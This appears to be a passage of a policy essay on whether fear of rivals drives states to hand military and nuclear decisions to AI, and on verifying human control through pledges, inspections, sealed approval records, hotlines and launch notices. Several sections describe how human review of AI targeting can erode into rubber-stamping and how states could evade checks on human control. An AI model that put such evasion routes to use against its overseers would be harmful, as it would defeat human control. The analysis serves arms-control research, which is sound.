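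The courts have split. In late August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government's written rationale was a four-page memorandum, and according to the judge, the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but the court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

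In the California case, government lawyers told the judge in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If the Pentagon has that much trouble evaluating a model from an American supplier, it can hardly be confident about what a Chinese model has been trusted to decide.

### Would leaders give up the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Leaders usually trust their own judgement, and this would be the most important decision of their lives. An elected politician who proposed handing it to software would probably lose office. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a launch. AI Frontiers also repeats Klare's objection that training data is lacking, and warns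 that an enemy might manipulate the software's inputs. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with the forces. It is much less persuasive if an attack has already killed the leadership. Soviet planners feared that situation and built Perimeter for it, even though Soviet rulers disliked sharing power. The procurement study is useful evidence about ordinary military AI, but a military would be unlikely to advertise for nuclear command software in requests that foreign researchers can read. The argument also does not settle the question for air defence and targeting, where AI Frontiers agrees that militaries are adopting AI quickly.

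States also adopt military AI for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about a rival's AI autonomy. Armed forces want to save money, time and staff, like any large employer, and most of their AI is in support work such as logistics and medicine. In the 2026 war against Iran, American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and to find hidden missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. The search was too large for human analysts, so these forces would have needed help whether people or AI were giving the orders on the Iranian side.

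Bureaucratic incentives can also encourage automation. Under Hegseth's strategy, future funding for an AI system will depend largely on how much the forces use it and what it achieves. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review. This gives officers who want to protect their budgets a reason to automate, whatever they believe about China. Companies that sell autonomous systems have an interest in encouraging them. Russia and China weren't Work's only reasons, either. He quoted a bank's advice that businesses that adopted AI late would become less competitive, and said it applied directly to the military.

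Officials can use talk of rivals to win budget fights, whether or not they believe it. Scharre suggests that they stress speed because they are trying to move a slow bureaucracy. Their speeches are therefore poor evidence of their motives. An official who warns of a Chinese lead may be frightened or may want a larger budget, and often both are probably true.

### The harm in believing in a race

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals in an arms race raise their military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. That figure is too old to settle the question in 2026, when Hegseth writes of "the AI arms race" and AI Frontiers describes it as more intense than earlier ones. Wallace's definition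 also requires the growth to come from competition rather than domestic causes, which is hard to establish here.

Scharre fears that officials who believe they are in a race will test less in order to field systems first. His example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and that effect later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the mistake happened without pressure from a foreign rival, but Scharre expects competition to add to such pressure.

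Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment is close to what Scharre warned against five years earlier, and it is the clearest sign in the public record that beliefs about competition have affected American policy on military AI. These beliefs affect how much risk the department will accept when it fields a system, but not directly whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Still, a department that puts unreliable agents into its kill chains early may delegate more than it meant to.

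The belief doesn't have to be true to have this effect. AI Frontiers describes the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had large leads in both weapons. An imaginary "autonomy gap" could last much longer, because nobody can count the decisions a rival has given to software the way they can count bombers and missiles.

### Delegation that nobody decided on

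All of these explanations, including the sceptical ones, assume that someone chooses to delegate. With decision-support systems, human judgement can disappear without that choice. At first, analysts might search for targets themselves while software also suggests some. Then the commander asks for more targets per day, and the analysts stop searching and only check the software's list. Later they check only the entries that the software marks as uncertain. An officer still approves every strike, and no order has transferred that authority to a machine.

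The Iran war shows how pace alone could do this. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes, day and night. Four minutes is not the time anyone spent on a target, because many officers worked in parallel and some targets were surely on lists prepared before the war. But if an analyst needs several hours to check the evidence behind one target, the force needs a great many analysts or has to check less. The US military says that people made the final decisions, which can be true even if those people had little basis for disagreeing with the software.

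An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, adds that the person paired with an AI agent will rarely have the expertise to audit its work. Commanders use the agent because it has knowledge or abilities they lack, so they defer to it. The essay argues this but doesn't measure it, and the argument fits some tasks better than others. An officer can look at a photograph and see that software has mistaken a bus for a truck, but can't easily check a probability that software has calculated from thousands of intercepted signals.

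The pride of leaders, which AI Frontiers points to, offers little protection here because nobody asks the leader to give anything up. Fear of a rival could still contribute by raising the pace. A commander who thinks the enemy selects targets in seconds may demand the same speed from his staff, who may achieve it by checking less. Fear would then have caused a delegation, but the only record would be a demand for speed.

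### What would count as proof

To show that a belief about a rival's autonomy caused a deliberate delegation, a historian would want to find these documents:

1. An intelligence assessment that the rival has let machines make a particular kind of decision.
2. A later paper in which officials conclude that their own people are therefore too slow or too exposed, and explain why better crews or safer command posts wouldn't be enough.
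3. An order that gives the decision to a machine.
4. An earlier refusal of the same proposal, from before the intelligence arrived.

It would be especially valuable to find that officials rejected a system when they thought the rival relied on people, then approved it after intelligence indicated otherwise. If the missiles and budget were the same both times, the change in belief would be the most likely cause of the approval. A decision to switch the system off after the intelligence proved wrong would be nearly as good evidence.

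No publicly known case seems to have all of this. Work held the belief and worried about the consequences, but in public he rejected delegating decisions to machines. Missile defence does delegate them, but its supporters justify this by the threat from missiles, not by rivals' autonomy. The closest historical parallel in Scharre's article is poison gas. He notes that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, which left soldiers on both sides worse off and gave neither side a significant advantage. States do sometimes copy what they fear a rival is developing, and they might do so with autonomy.

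The lack of documents is only mild evidence that the chain is not operating. Officials would have a political reason to announce that China had handed its decisions to machines, since Horowitz's findings suggest that the news would make autonomous weapons more popular. In 2026 American officials have instead talked mostly about fast missiles, a race for AI and control over suppliers. But an intelligence assessment of Chinese command software would be among a government's most closely guarded papers. The American report on the Soviet VRYAN model stayed secret for 25 years.

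## Can a state prove that people still make its decisions?

A government that has kept people in charge of its weapons has good reason to want its rival to know this, but the proof is in software and standing orders, which satellites cannot photograph.

Arms control has mostly dealt with things inspectors can see. A ban on all armed drones would have been fairly easy to check, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, because bomb bays, wing mounts and guns are visible from outside. But around 40 countries now own armed drones and won't give them up soon. As with the Altius drones, the same hardware can work with or without an operator's approval. Inspectors could in principle read the control software, but armed forces would think that far too intrusive and could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Altmann, a physicist who supports a ban on autonomous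 weapons, concludes that it is virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself.

Even on the day of the inspection, reading the software might not show whether people still make the decisions. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no equivalent, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

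Inspectors would also need a clear definition of human control, and SIPRI found little clarity about what states mean by it. An officer who has thirty seconds to veto a launch would count as human control under some definitions but not others. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

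### Bluffing in both directions

A state that wants its rival to believe in an automated threat has the same problem. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that it is unlikely to share the source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats win concessions, a state also has a reason to claim it has such a system without taking the risk of building one. A state that has automated can also claim that people are still in charge, hoping its rival will stay slow.

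Schwartz and Horowitz list things that might make a claim of automation more believable. A leader who announces the system in public stakes their reputation on it, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm the claim. People may also believe a government that is losing a war, or one known to distrust its officers. These are fairly weak signs. A losing government, for example, is more likely to take a desperate risk, but it also has more reason to bluff.

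Bluffing to reassure a rival is harder than bluffing to threaten it. A threat can work if the rival thinks there is a modest chance that it is real, but a frightened state will keep automating until it thinks its rival probably hasn't automated.

Bluffing about strength has backfired before. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. When Washington learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A state that falsely boasts of automated retaliation could likewise push its rival to automate.

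### What a pledge and an inspection are worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state is 60% sure its rival has automated. In the earlier worked example, where the threshold was 0.5, it would then automate too. The rival now pledges to keep people in charge. Of the states that really do so, 95% would make this pledge, but so would 85% of the states that don't, because it costs them little. By Bayes's rule, the state's belief that its rival has automated becomes

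0.6 × 0.85 / (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.51 / 0.89 ≈ 0.57.

The state still automates. Now suppose that the rival instead lets inspectors examine a record of its human approvals, and that 90% of honest states and 20% of dishonest ones would pass. If the rival passes, the belief becomes

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25,

and the state keeps its own people in charge. The table adds what happens if the rival refuses to pledge or fails the inspection.

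| What the rival does | Honest states that would do this | Dishonest states that would do this | Belief that it has automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges human control | 95% | 85% | 57% |
| Refuses to pledge | 5% | 15% | 82% |
| Passes the inspection | 90% | 20% | 25% |
| Fails the inspection | 10% | 80% | 92% |

Refusing to pledge that people will keep making its decisions hurts a state's reputation much more than pledging helps it. Nearly every state therefore has a reason to pledge, whether or not it means it, so the pledge is weak evidence. Repeating it doesn't help, since a state willing to lie once will probably lie again.

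The inspection is useful only while cheating is difficult. If 60% of dishonest states could pass, the belief would fall only to 50%, which is the threshold. The result also goes out of date. After a pass, the state's belief returns to 50% once it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a rival that had people in charge during the inspection has since changed its software.

### Sealing the record of an approval

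One proposal gives up on proving what a weapon could do and tries to show who ordered the attacks it actually made. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set it out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for a group of scientists who campaign against such weapons, and Altmann updated it in 2024. It works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
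2. Software computes a hash of the record. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone later changes a single bit, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command to fire.
4. The station sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
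5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
6. After a suspicious attack, or at random, the organisation asks for the original record and computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, the record is unaltered.

The organisation would wait months, but probably not much more than a year, so that the record could no longer help an enemy on the battlefield. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

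A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has edited the record since the attack, but the record could have been misleading from the start. An operator might press the button whenever a light came on, or software might issue the command while someone sat at the console only to be filmed. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. A state could also keep some weapons without glass boxes.

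Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically. He suggests two warning signs: reactions too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. He and Gubrud also argued in 2013 that a state would have to test autonomous weapons on a large scale, which would be hard to hide. But a state could do much of the testing in simulation, or on the automatic missile defences that their proposed treaty would allow.

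For nuclear weapons, the scheme's proof would come too late, after the attack. Nuclear states could instead seal the records of exercises and false alarms, and later use them to show that officers had made the decisions. This would be evidence of how the system normally runs, but a state could still use a different setting in a war. Altmann thinks sealed records could be useful even before a treaty, if both sides trusted an intermediary to hold the hashes.

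### Inspecting command posts

A simpler check is whether a force has enough people to make all the decisions it claims they make. Suppose an air-defence command has 20 officers on duty, and each needs 30 seconds to judge a target. Together they can approve 40 shots a minute. If inspectors see the command fire 200 times a minute in an exercise, the officers can't have approved most of those shots individually.

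Altmann recommends inspecting bases and observing manoeuvres, which European states have already agreed to for conventional forces. Neither requires new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which covers inspections of data centres and chip factories, rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors can expose a false claim of human control by counting staff, but the count can't confirm that people make the decisions. A government could fill the room with officers who would have nothing to do in a war, or run the exercise slowly while foreigners were watching. Counting is also almost useless for nuclear launch, where one person can make the only decision that matters. Inspectors would have to examine the communications equipment and its software to learn whether the launch order can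 go out without that person.

### Checks designed for AI agreements

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements addresses a different fear, that a state will secretly develop or run a very powerful model. It relies largely on the fact that such models need large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to give a verifier evidence of what data enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without the owner being able to tamper with that evidence.

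If these methods worked, they could reveal that a military was running a large model, and perhaps which of its outputs had left the data centre, but not whether an officer had thought about an output before approving it. A military could also evade them by running the model on undeclared chips.

Hardware is the wrong thing to monitor for automated launch, because a launch rule needs almost no computing power. Perimeter's designers relied on 1970s electronics, and almost any modern computer could check the same launch conditions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines where enforcement becomes infeasible as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

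Combining weak checks might help, since a cheating state would have to get past all of them. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that it is not very clear how to combine checks without creating new vulnerabilities. Schwartz and Horowitz expect compliance with a ban on automated nuclear launch to be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify.

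Better technology may not be enough. Panda (2026) writes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear agreements have been political, and he expects the same for AI.

### Enough access to verify, enough to attack

One such obstacle is that inspectors also see things they did not come to check. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state can usually prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access, but the same access may help the rival defeat it.

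In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than attack or arm. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more access than is safe. If monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon.

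Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002, mostly on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. In the table's terms, Iraq was an honest state that failed the inspection because it was protecting other secrets. The great powers did manage to limit large warships between the world wars, because spies could count the ships without any state having to admit inspectors.

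A nuclear command post is close to the worst case for this trade-off. To confirm that people approve launches, an inspector would want to know where those people sit, who can replace them, how their order travels and how long it takes. An enemy planning a decapitation strike would want the same information. In the numerical example, an inspection reassures only if it catches more than 40% of dishonest states. If a government believes that any inspection able to catch more than 30% would expose its command system, no inspection would be acceptable to both sides. The states most tempted to automate are those that doubt their forces or leaders would survive an attack, so they would probably also find inspection most dangerous.

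Delegation is even harder to verify than the weapons in Coe and Vaynman's model. They assume that arming takes repeated investment, so a monitor has time to catch it, and that perfect monitoring is possible if a state allows enough access. A state that can automate by changing a setting could pass every inspection in peacetime and make the change on the first day of a crisis. To rule this out, inspectors would have to stay where the decisions are made, including during the crisis.

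The sealed records ease the trade-off by delaying disclosure until the secrets are out of date. Gubrud and Altmann say that someone who stole the database of hashes would find only "strings of gibberish". This seems slightly too confident, because the time stamps stored with the hashes would show when and how often a force had fired. A bigger drawback is that the delay also applies to reassurance. A record that arrives a year later can't calm anyone during a ten-day crisis, although a long history of honest record-keeping might.

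### When more information raises the risk

Some models suggest that rivals can be safer when they know less about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

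How much the teams know affects how much safety they give up. Take two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

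Full information is dangerous because two teams may learn that they are almost level. A small cut in safety could then decide the race, so both teams make that cut. But full information can be less risky than teams knowing only their own capability if they mind losing less. If losing is half as bad as a disaster and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both.

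In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race decisive if small leads matter a lot. In the case they plot, once decisiveness exceeds 6, telling both sides everything is riskier than leaving each with only its own figures. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness is safer, because states that discover a wide gap tend to compete less.

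These models fit delegation only in part. They describe a race to be first, whereas a state can delegate a decision at any time and its rival can still do so later. The information in the models is about capability and is always true, so states cannot bluff. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas two automated forces can both make mistakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's safety matters too, and found that states then take even less care.

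The models best fit a crisis in which leaders think a few seconds will decide the outcome. In such a highly decisive race, two militaries that learned they were equally fast might each drop a human check to get ahead. The models therefore give states reason to be cautious about revealing how quickly a command system responds, but much less reason to hide that an officer has to approve the response. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a full record of an approval also reveals how long the officer took.

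Openness is more directly dangerous if the rival really has automated, because an honest inspection would then confirm the other state's fear. Whether this does harm depends on what that state believed beforehand. If it thought there was a 60% chance that its rival had automated, it was going to automate anyway, so an inspection can only help. If it put the chance at 40%, it would have kept people in charge without an inspection. It should expect its rival to fail the inspection 38% of the time, and a failure would raise its estimate to 84%, well past the threshold for automating. About one in six of those failures would be by a rival that had not automated.

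## Which transparency measures could stop states automating out of fear?

Governments are unlikely to open their nuclear command posts to inspectors soon, so a state that wants to calm its rival has to use weaker tools. The usual ones are confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information, notifications and rules of conduct meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals. Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) also includes steps that a state takes alone among these measures.

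Most of these measures date from the Cold War, and their designers weren't thinking about software. Only a few address the belief that a rival has let machines make its decisions. The others are meant to give people more time to decide, or fewer false reasons to hurry.

### Pledges of human control

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese statement a valuable first step.

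The important difference between the two promises is the word "informing", which appears only in the 2022 wording. If a president orders a launch after software sorts the sensor data and reports an attack, the president has kept to the Lima wording but perhaps not to the 2022 wording. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data, as quoted in Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). This statement doesn't show that Washington has broken its promise, but a Chinese or Russian analyst would struggle to tell what the promise forbids.

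The General Assembly first voted on the subject on 1 December 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states supported a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Forty-four abstained and nine opposed it, including the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear weapons state either voted against it or abstained.

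The United States, France and Britain therefore voted against a resolution very similar to their own promise. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it might lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France and Britain did not oppose that companion resolution, so they probably objected to something specific to the nuclear one. They may have objected to its link to disarmament, since the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens with the statement that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. Or they may have objected to its scope, because it covers whole command and communications systems and not just the decision to launch.

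Neither objection implies that a government wants machines to decide. In the earlier invented example, refusing to pledge raised a rival's suspicion from 60% to 82%, but an analyst who treated the French vote as such a refusal would infer far too much from it.

The treaty's 2026 review conference was a better test, because it works by consensus. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran. AI wasn't the cause, but negotiators had already removed the wording on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed that wording in earlier drafts.

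If that report is right, it is the most useful recent evidence of where the nuclear states stand, because the other four that the treaty recognises apparently did not object to the wording. Russia's motive is unclear. The head of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, and a promise of human control would raise questions about that system. Russia may also have refused the text because its opponents liked it, or to keep a concession for later bargaining.

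| State | Promise of human control | Assembly vote, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | With Britain and France in 2022, with China in 2024 | Against |
| Britain | 2022 | Against |
| France | 2022 | Against |
| China | With the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Russia | None comparable known | Against |

Little had changed by early December 2026. The Assembly had put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but no result of a new vote seems to be public. Mexico's foreign minister was still promoting the principle in Madrid on 3 November, according to *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026). On 4 December, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, but no nuclear power attended the meeting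 (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*).

On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wanted the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims, and the first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons or armed forces. The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, among them Russia and China, so the compact would be a good place to add a sentence on nuclear command. But Britain would be asking for it a little over a year after voting against the Assembly's version.

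Pledges are the only one of these measures aimed directly at the belief that a rival has automated, but they are the easiest to fake. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) adds that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the Assembly's resolution can do. Defenders can reply that a pledge starts the bargaining over details. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must now turn the principle into operational safeguards. They could agree, for example, that every launch order requires a code that only a person holds. Compliance would still be hard to verify, but both sides would know what the promise meant.

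### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a direct teleprinter link, which their leaders first used in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel and the United States both called a mistake. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet officers could have taken the flight for the start of an American intervention.

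A hotline addresses leaders' conclusion that there is no time for people to decide. It gives them a way to ask the rival questions and a reason to wait, though it doesn't show whether the rival has automated anything.

A rival may not answer a crisis line. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Some Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, because they believe the lines let American forces operate close to China at less risk. Beijing might answer in a more serious crisis, but other states should not rely on that.

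Hotlines between leaders have a second weakness, which automation makes worse. A call takes minutes to arrange, and it helps only if someone at each end can stop the software. If two states had automated their air defences, a line between the duty officers who can switch them to manual control would be more useful than one between presidents. Even that line would be too slow once shooting had started if autonomous swarms reacted as fast as Altmann and Sauer fear.

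### Notices of missile launches

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a strategic ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the missile will come down, and it goes between two centres staffed around the clock.

The 1988 agreement on launch notices has lasted well. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The two sides had by then exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under that treaty. Russia stopped sending those but said it would keep sending the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement. New START expired in early 2026. A practice that both militaries find useful can apparently continue after the arms control around it ends.

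China has a similar agreement with Russia but none with the United States. It did give Washington some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

The 1988 agreement didn't cover Norway's research rocket of January 1995, because it was neither American nor a strategic missile. But Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, in a diplomatic note that it also sent to other countries. By the usual account, Russia's foreign ministry didn't pass the note on to the warning crews in time. The note also gave a period of several weeks instead of a launch time, because the scientists had to wait for suitable northern lights.

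The notice's vague date mattered much less than its failed delivery. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm showing only a few missiles had about a 9% chance of being real. The table shows how a launch notice changes that figure, assuming the announced rocket is either equally likely to fly on any day of a 25-day period or has a 0.95 probability of flying on an announced day.

| What the crew knows | Chance that the alarm is real |
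|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| A launch is due within a 25-day period | 0.2% |
| A launch is due today | 0.01% |

Even the loose notice cuts the danger by a factor of almost 40, but only if the radar operator has read it.

An attacker could announce a missile test as cover for a first shot at a capital. However, each notice covers one missile flying between two stated places, and a strike large enough to disarm a nuclear state would look very different. A bigger weakness is that notices don't cover every launch. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries' agreement on notifying missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, and no one can give advance notice of an accident.

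Automated warning systems would need the same launch notices in a form their software can use. A diplomatic note that sits in a foreign ministry would not help a program, just as it did not help the officers at Olenegorsk in 1995. Engineers could fix that fault by feeding the notices straight into the warning software, but this would also give an enemy one more channel to tamper with.

### Watching the same screens

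In 1999, American and Russian officials worried that computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900, and that early-warning systems might go blank or show false attacks as a result. So from late December until mid-January, about 20 Russian officers sat beside American officers at an air force base in Colorado, watching American warning data with a line open to Moscow. The feared failure did not happen, but the officers reportedly saw launches, including short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya.

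In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent with a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where both sides would pool data from their warning systems. The centre never opened. The governments couldn't agree on who would pay taxes on the American equipment or who would be liable if something went wrong. Relations also worsened, in part over American missile defence. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the plan, without result.

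The politics of 1999 were hardly better, since Russia had broken off most military contacts that spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The differences in design probably explain more:

- The temporary centre had a deadline that no lawyer could postpone.
- It was on American soil and used American data, so Russia had little to reveal and the United States had no Russian tax or liability law to worry about.
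- It would close within weeks, and neither side was setting a precedent it would have to live with.
- The suspected culprit was a software fault, so taking part didn't mean admitting distrust of the other side or weakness in one's own radars.

The permanent centre had none of these advantages. A dispute about taxes could delay it for years because opening a year later would have no particular consequences.

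A shared warning centre is meant to stop a false alarm from persuading leaders that they have only minutes to act. It would work well for a research rocket or a third country's missile, but badly for the alarm leaders fear most, an apparent attack by the rival itself. A rival that was really attacking would send the centre data showing no missiles. If a leader is 91% sure of an attack after a satellite alarm, and the rival's data would show no missiles whether or not it was attacking, the leader should still be 91% sure after seeing that data.

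At a joint centre, contact between officers may be more valuable than the data. An officer who has sat beside a foreign colleague for three weeks knows something about how the other side checks an alarm, and could notice if it stopped checking. A joint centre is the closest thing to an inspection of human control that both countries have accepted, but it shows only the habits of the officers a state chooses to send and can't reveal how its command posts are set up.

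A new computer fault that worried everybody could recreate the conditions of 1999. A temporary exchange tied to a fixed date, such as the day two countries switch on new warning software, looks more achievable than another permanent centre.

### Rules for encounters

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* hit Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, both navies promised to stay well clear of each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Their officers met every year to review complaints, usually without diplomats or publicity.

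Serious incidents became rarer. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without clashing. But the agreement didn't settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go, and in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Written rules have done less to prevent dangerous encounters between the United States and China. The two countries agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. The Soviet navy operated worldwide and had as much to lose from collisions as the American navy. China mostly meets American forces near its own coast and wants them to leave, so some danger serves its interests.

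Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an equivalent of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. Under the 1972 agreement, captains could be trusted to follow both the rules and their purpose. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that people can follow instructions such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while machines could not. Software now copes with vague instructions much better than it did in 2021, but a commander still can't foresee every situation a drone boat will meet, and two navies' programs may handle the same unexpected situation differently.

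An agreement of this kind could require states to mark uncrewed vessels, or to program them not to fire in response to a warning shot. It could also set a minimum distance, which the 1972 agreement did not. Suppose two uncrewed boats approach each other, each at 20 metres per second, and an officer ashore needs 60 seconds to judge what is happening. The boats close at 40 metres per second, so they must stay at least 2,400 metres apart to give the officer that time. At 500 metres the officer has 12.5 seconds, and a navy that expects such encounters will be tempted to automate the decision.

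A distance rule removes part of the reason for delegating decisions to machines. It works for boats because they are slow. To give an officer 60 seconds against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound, the rule would have to keep the launcher about 40 kilometres away, which is more than rival navies would accept in a busy strait.

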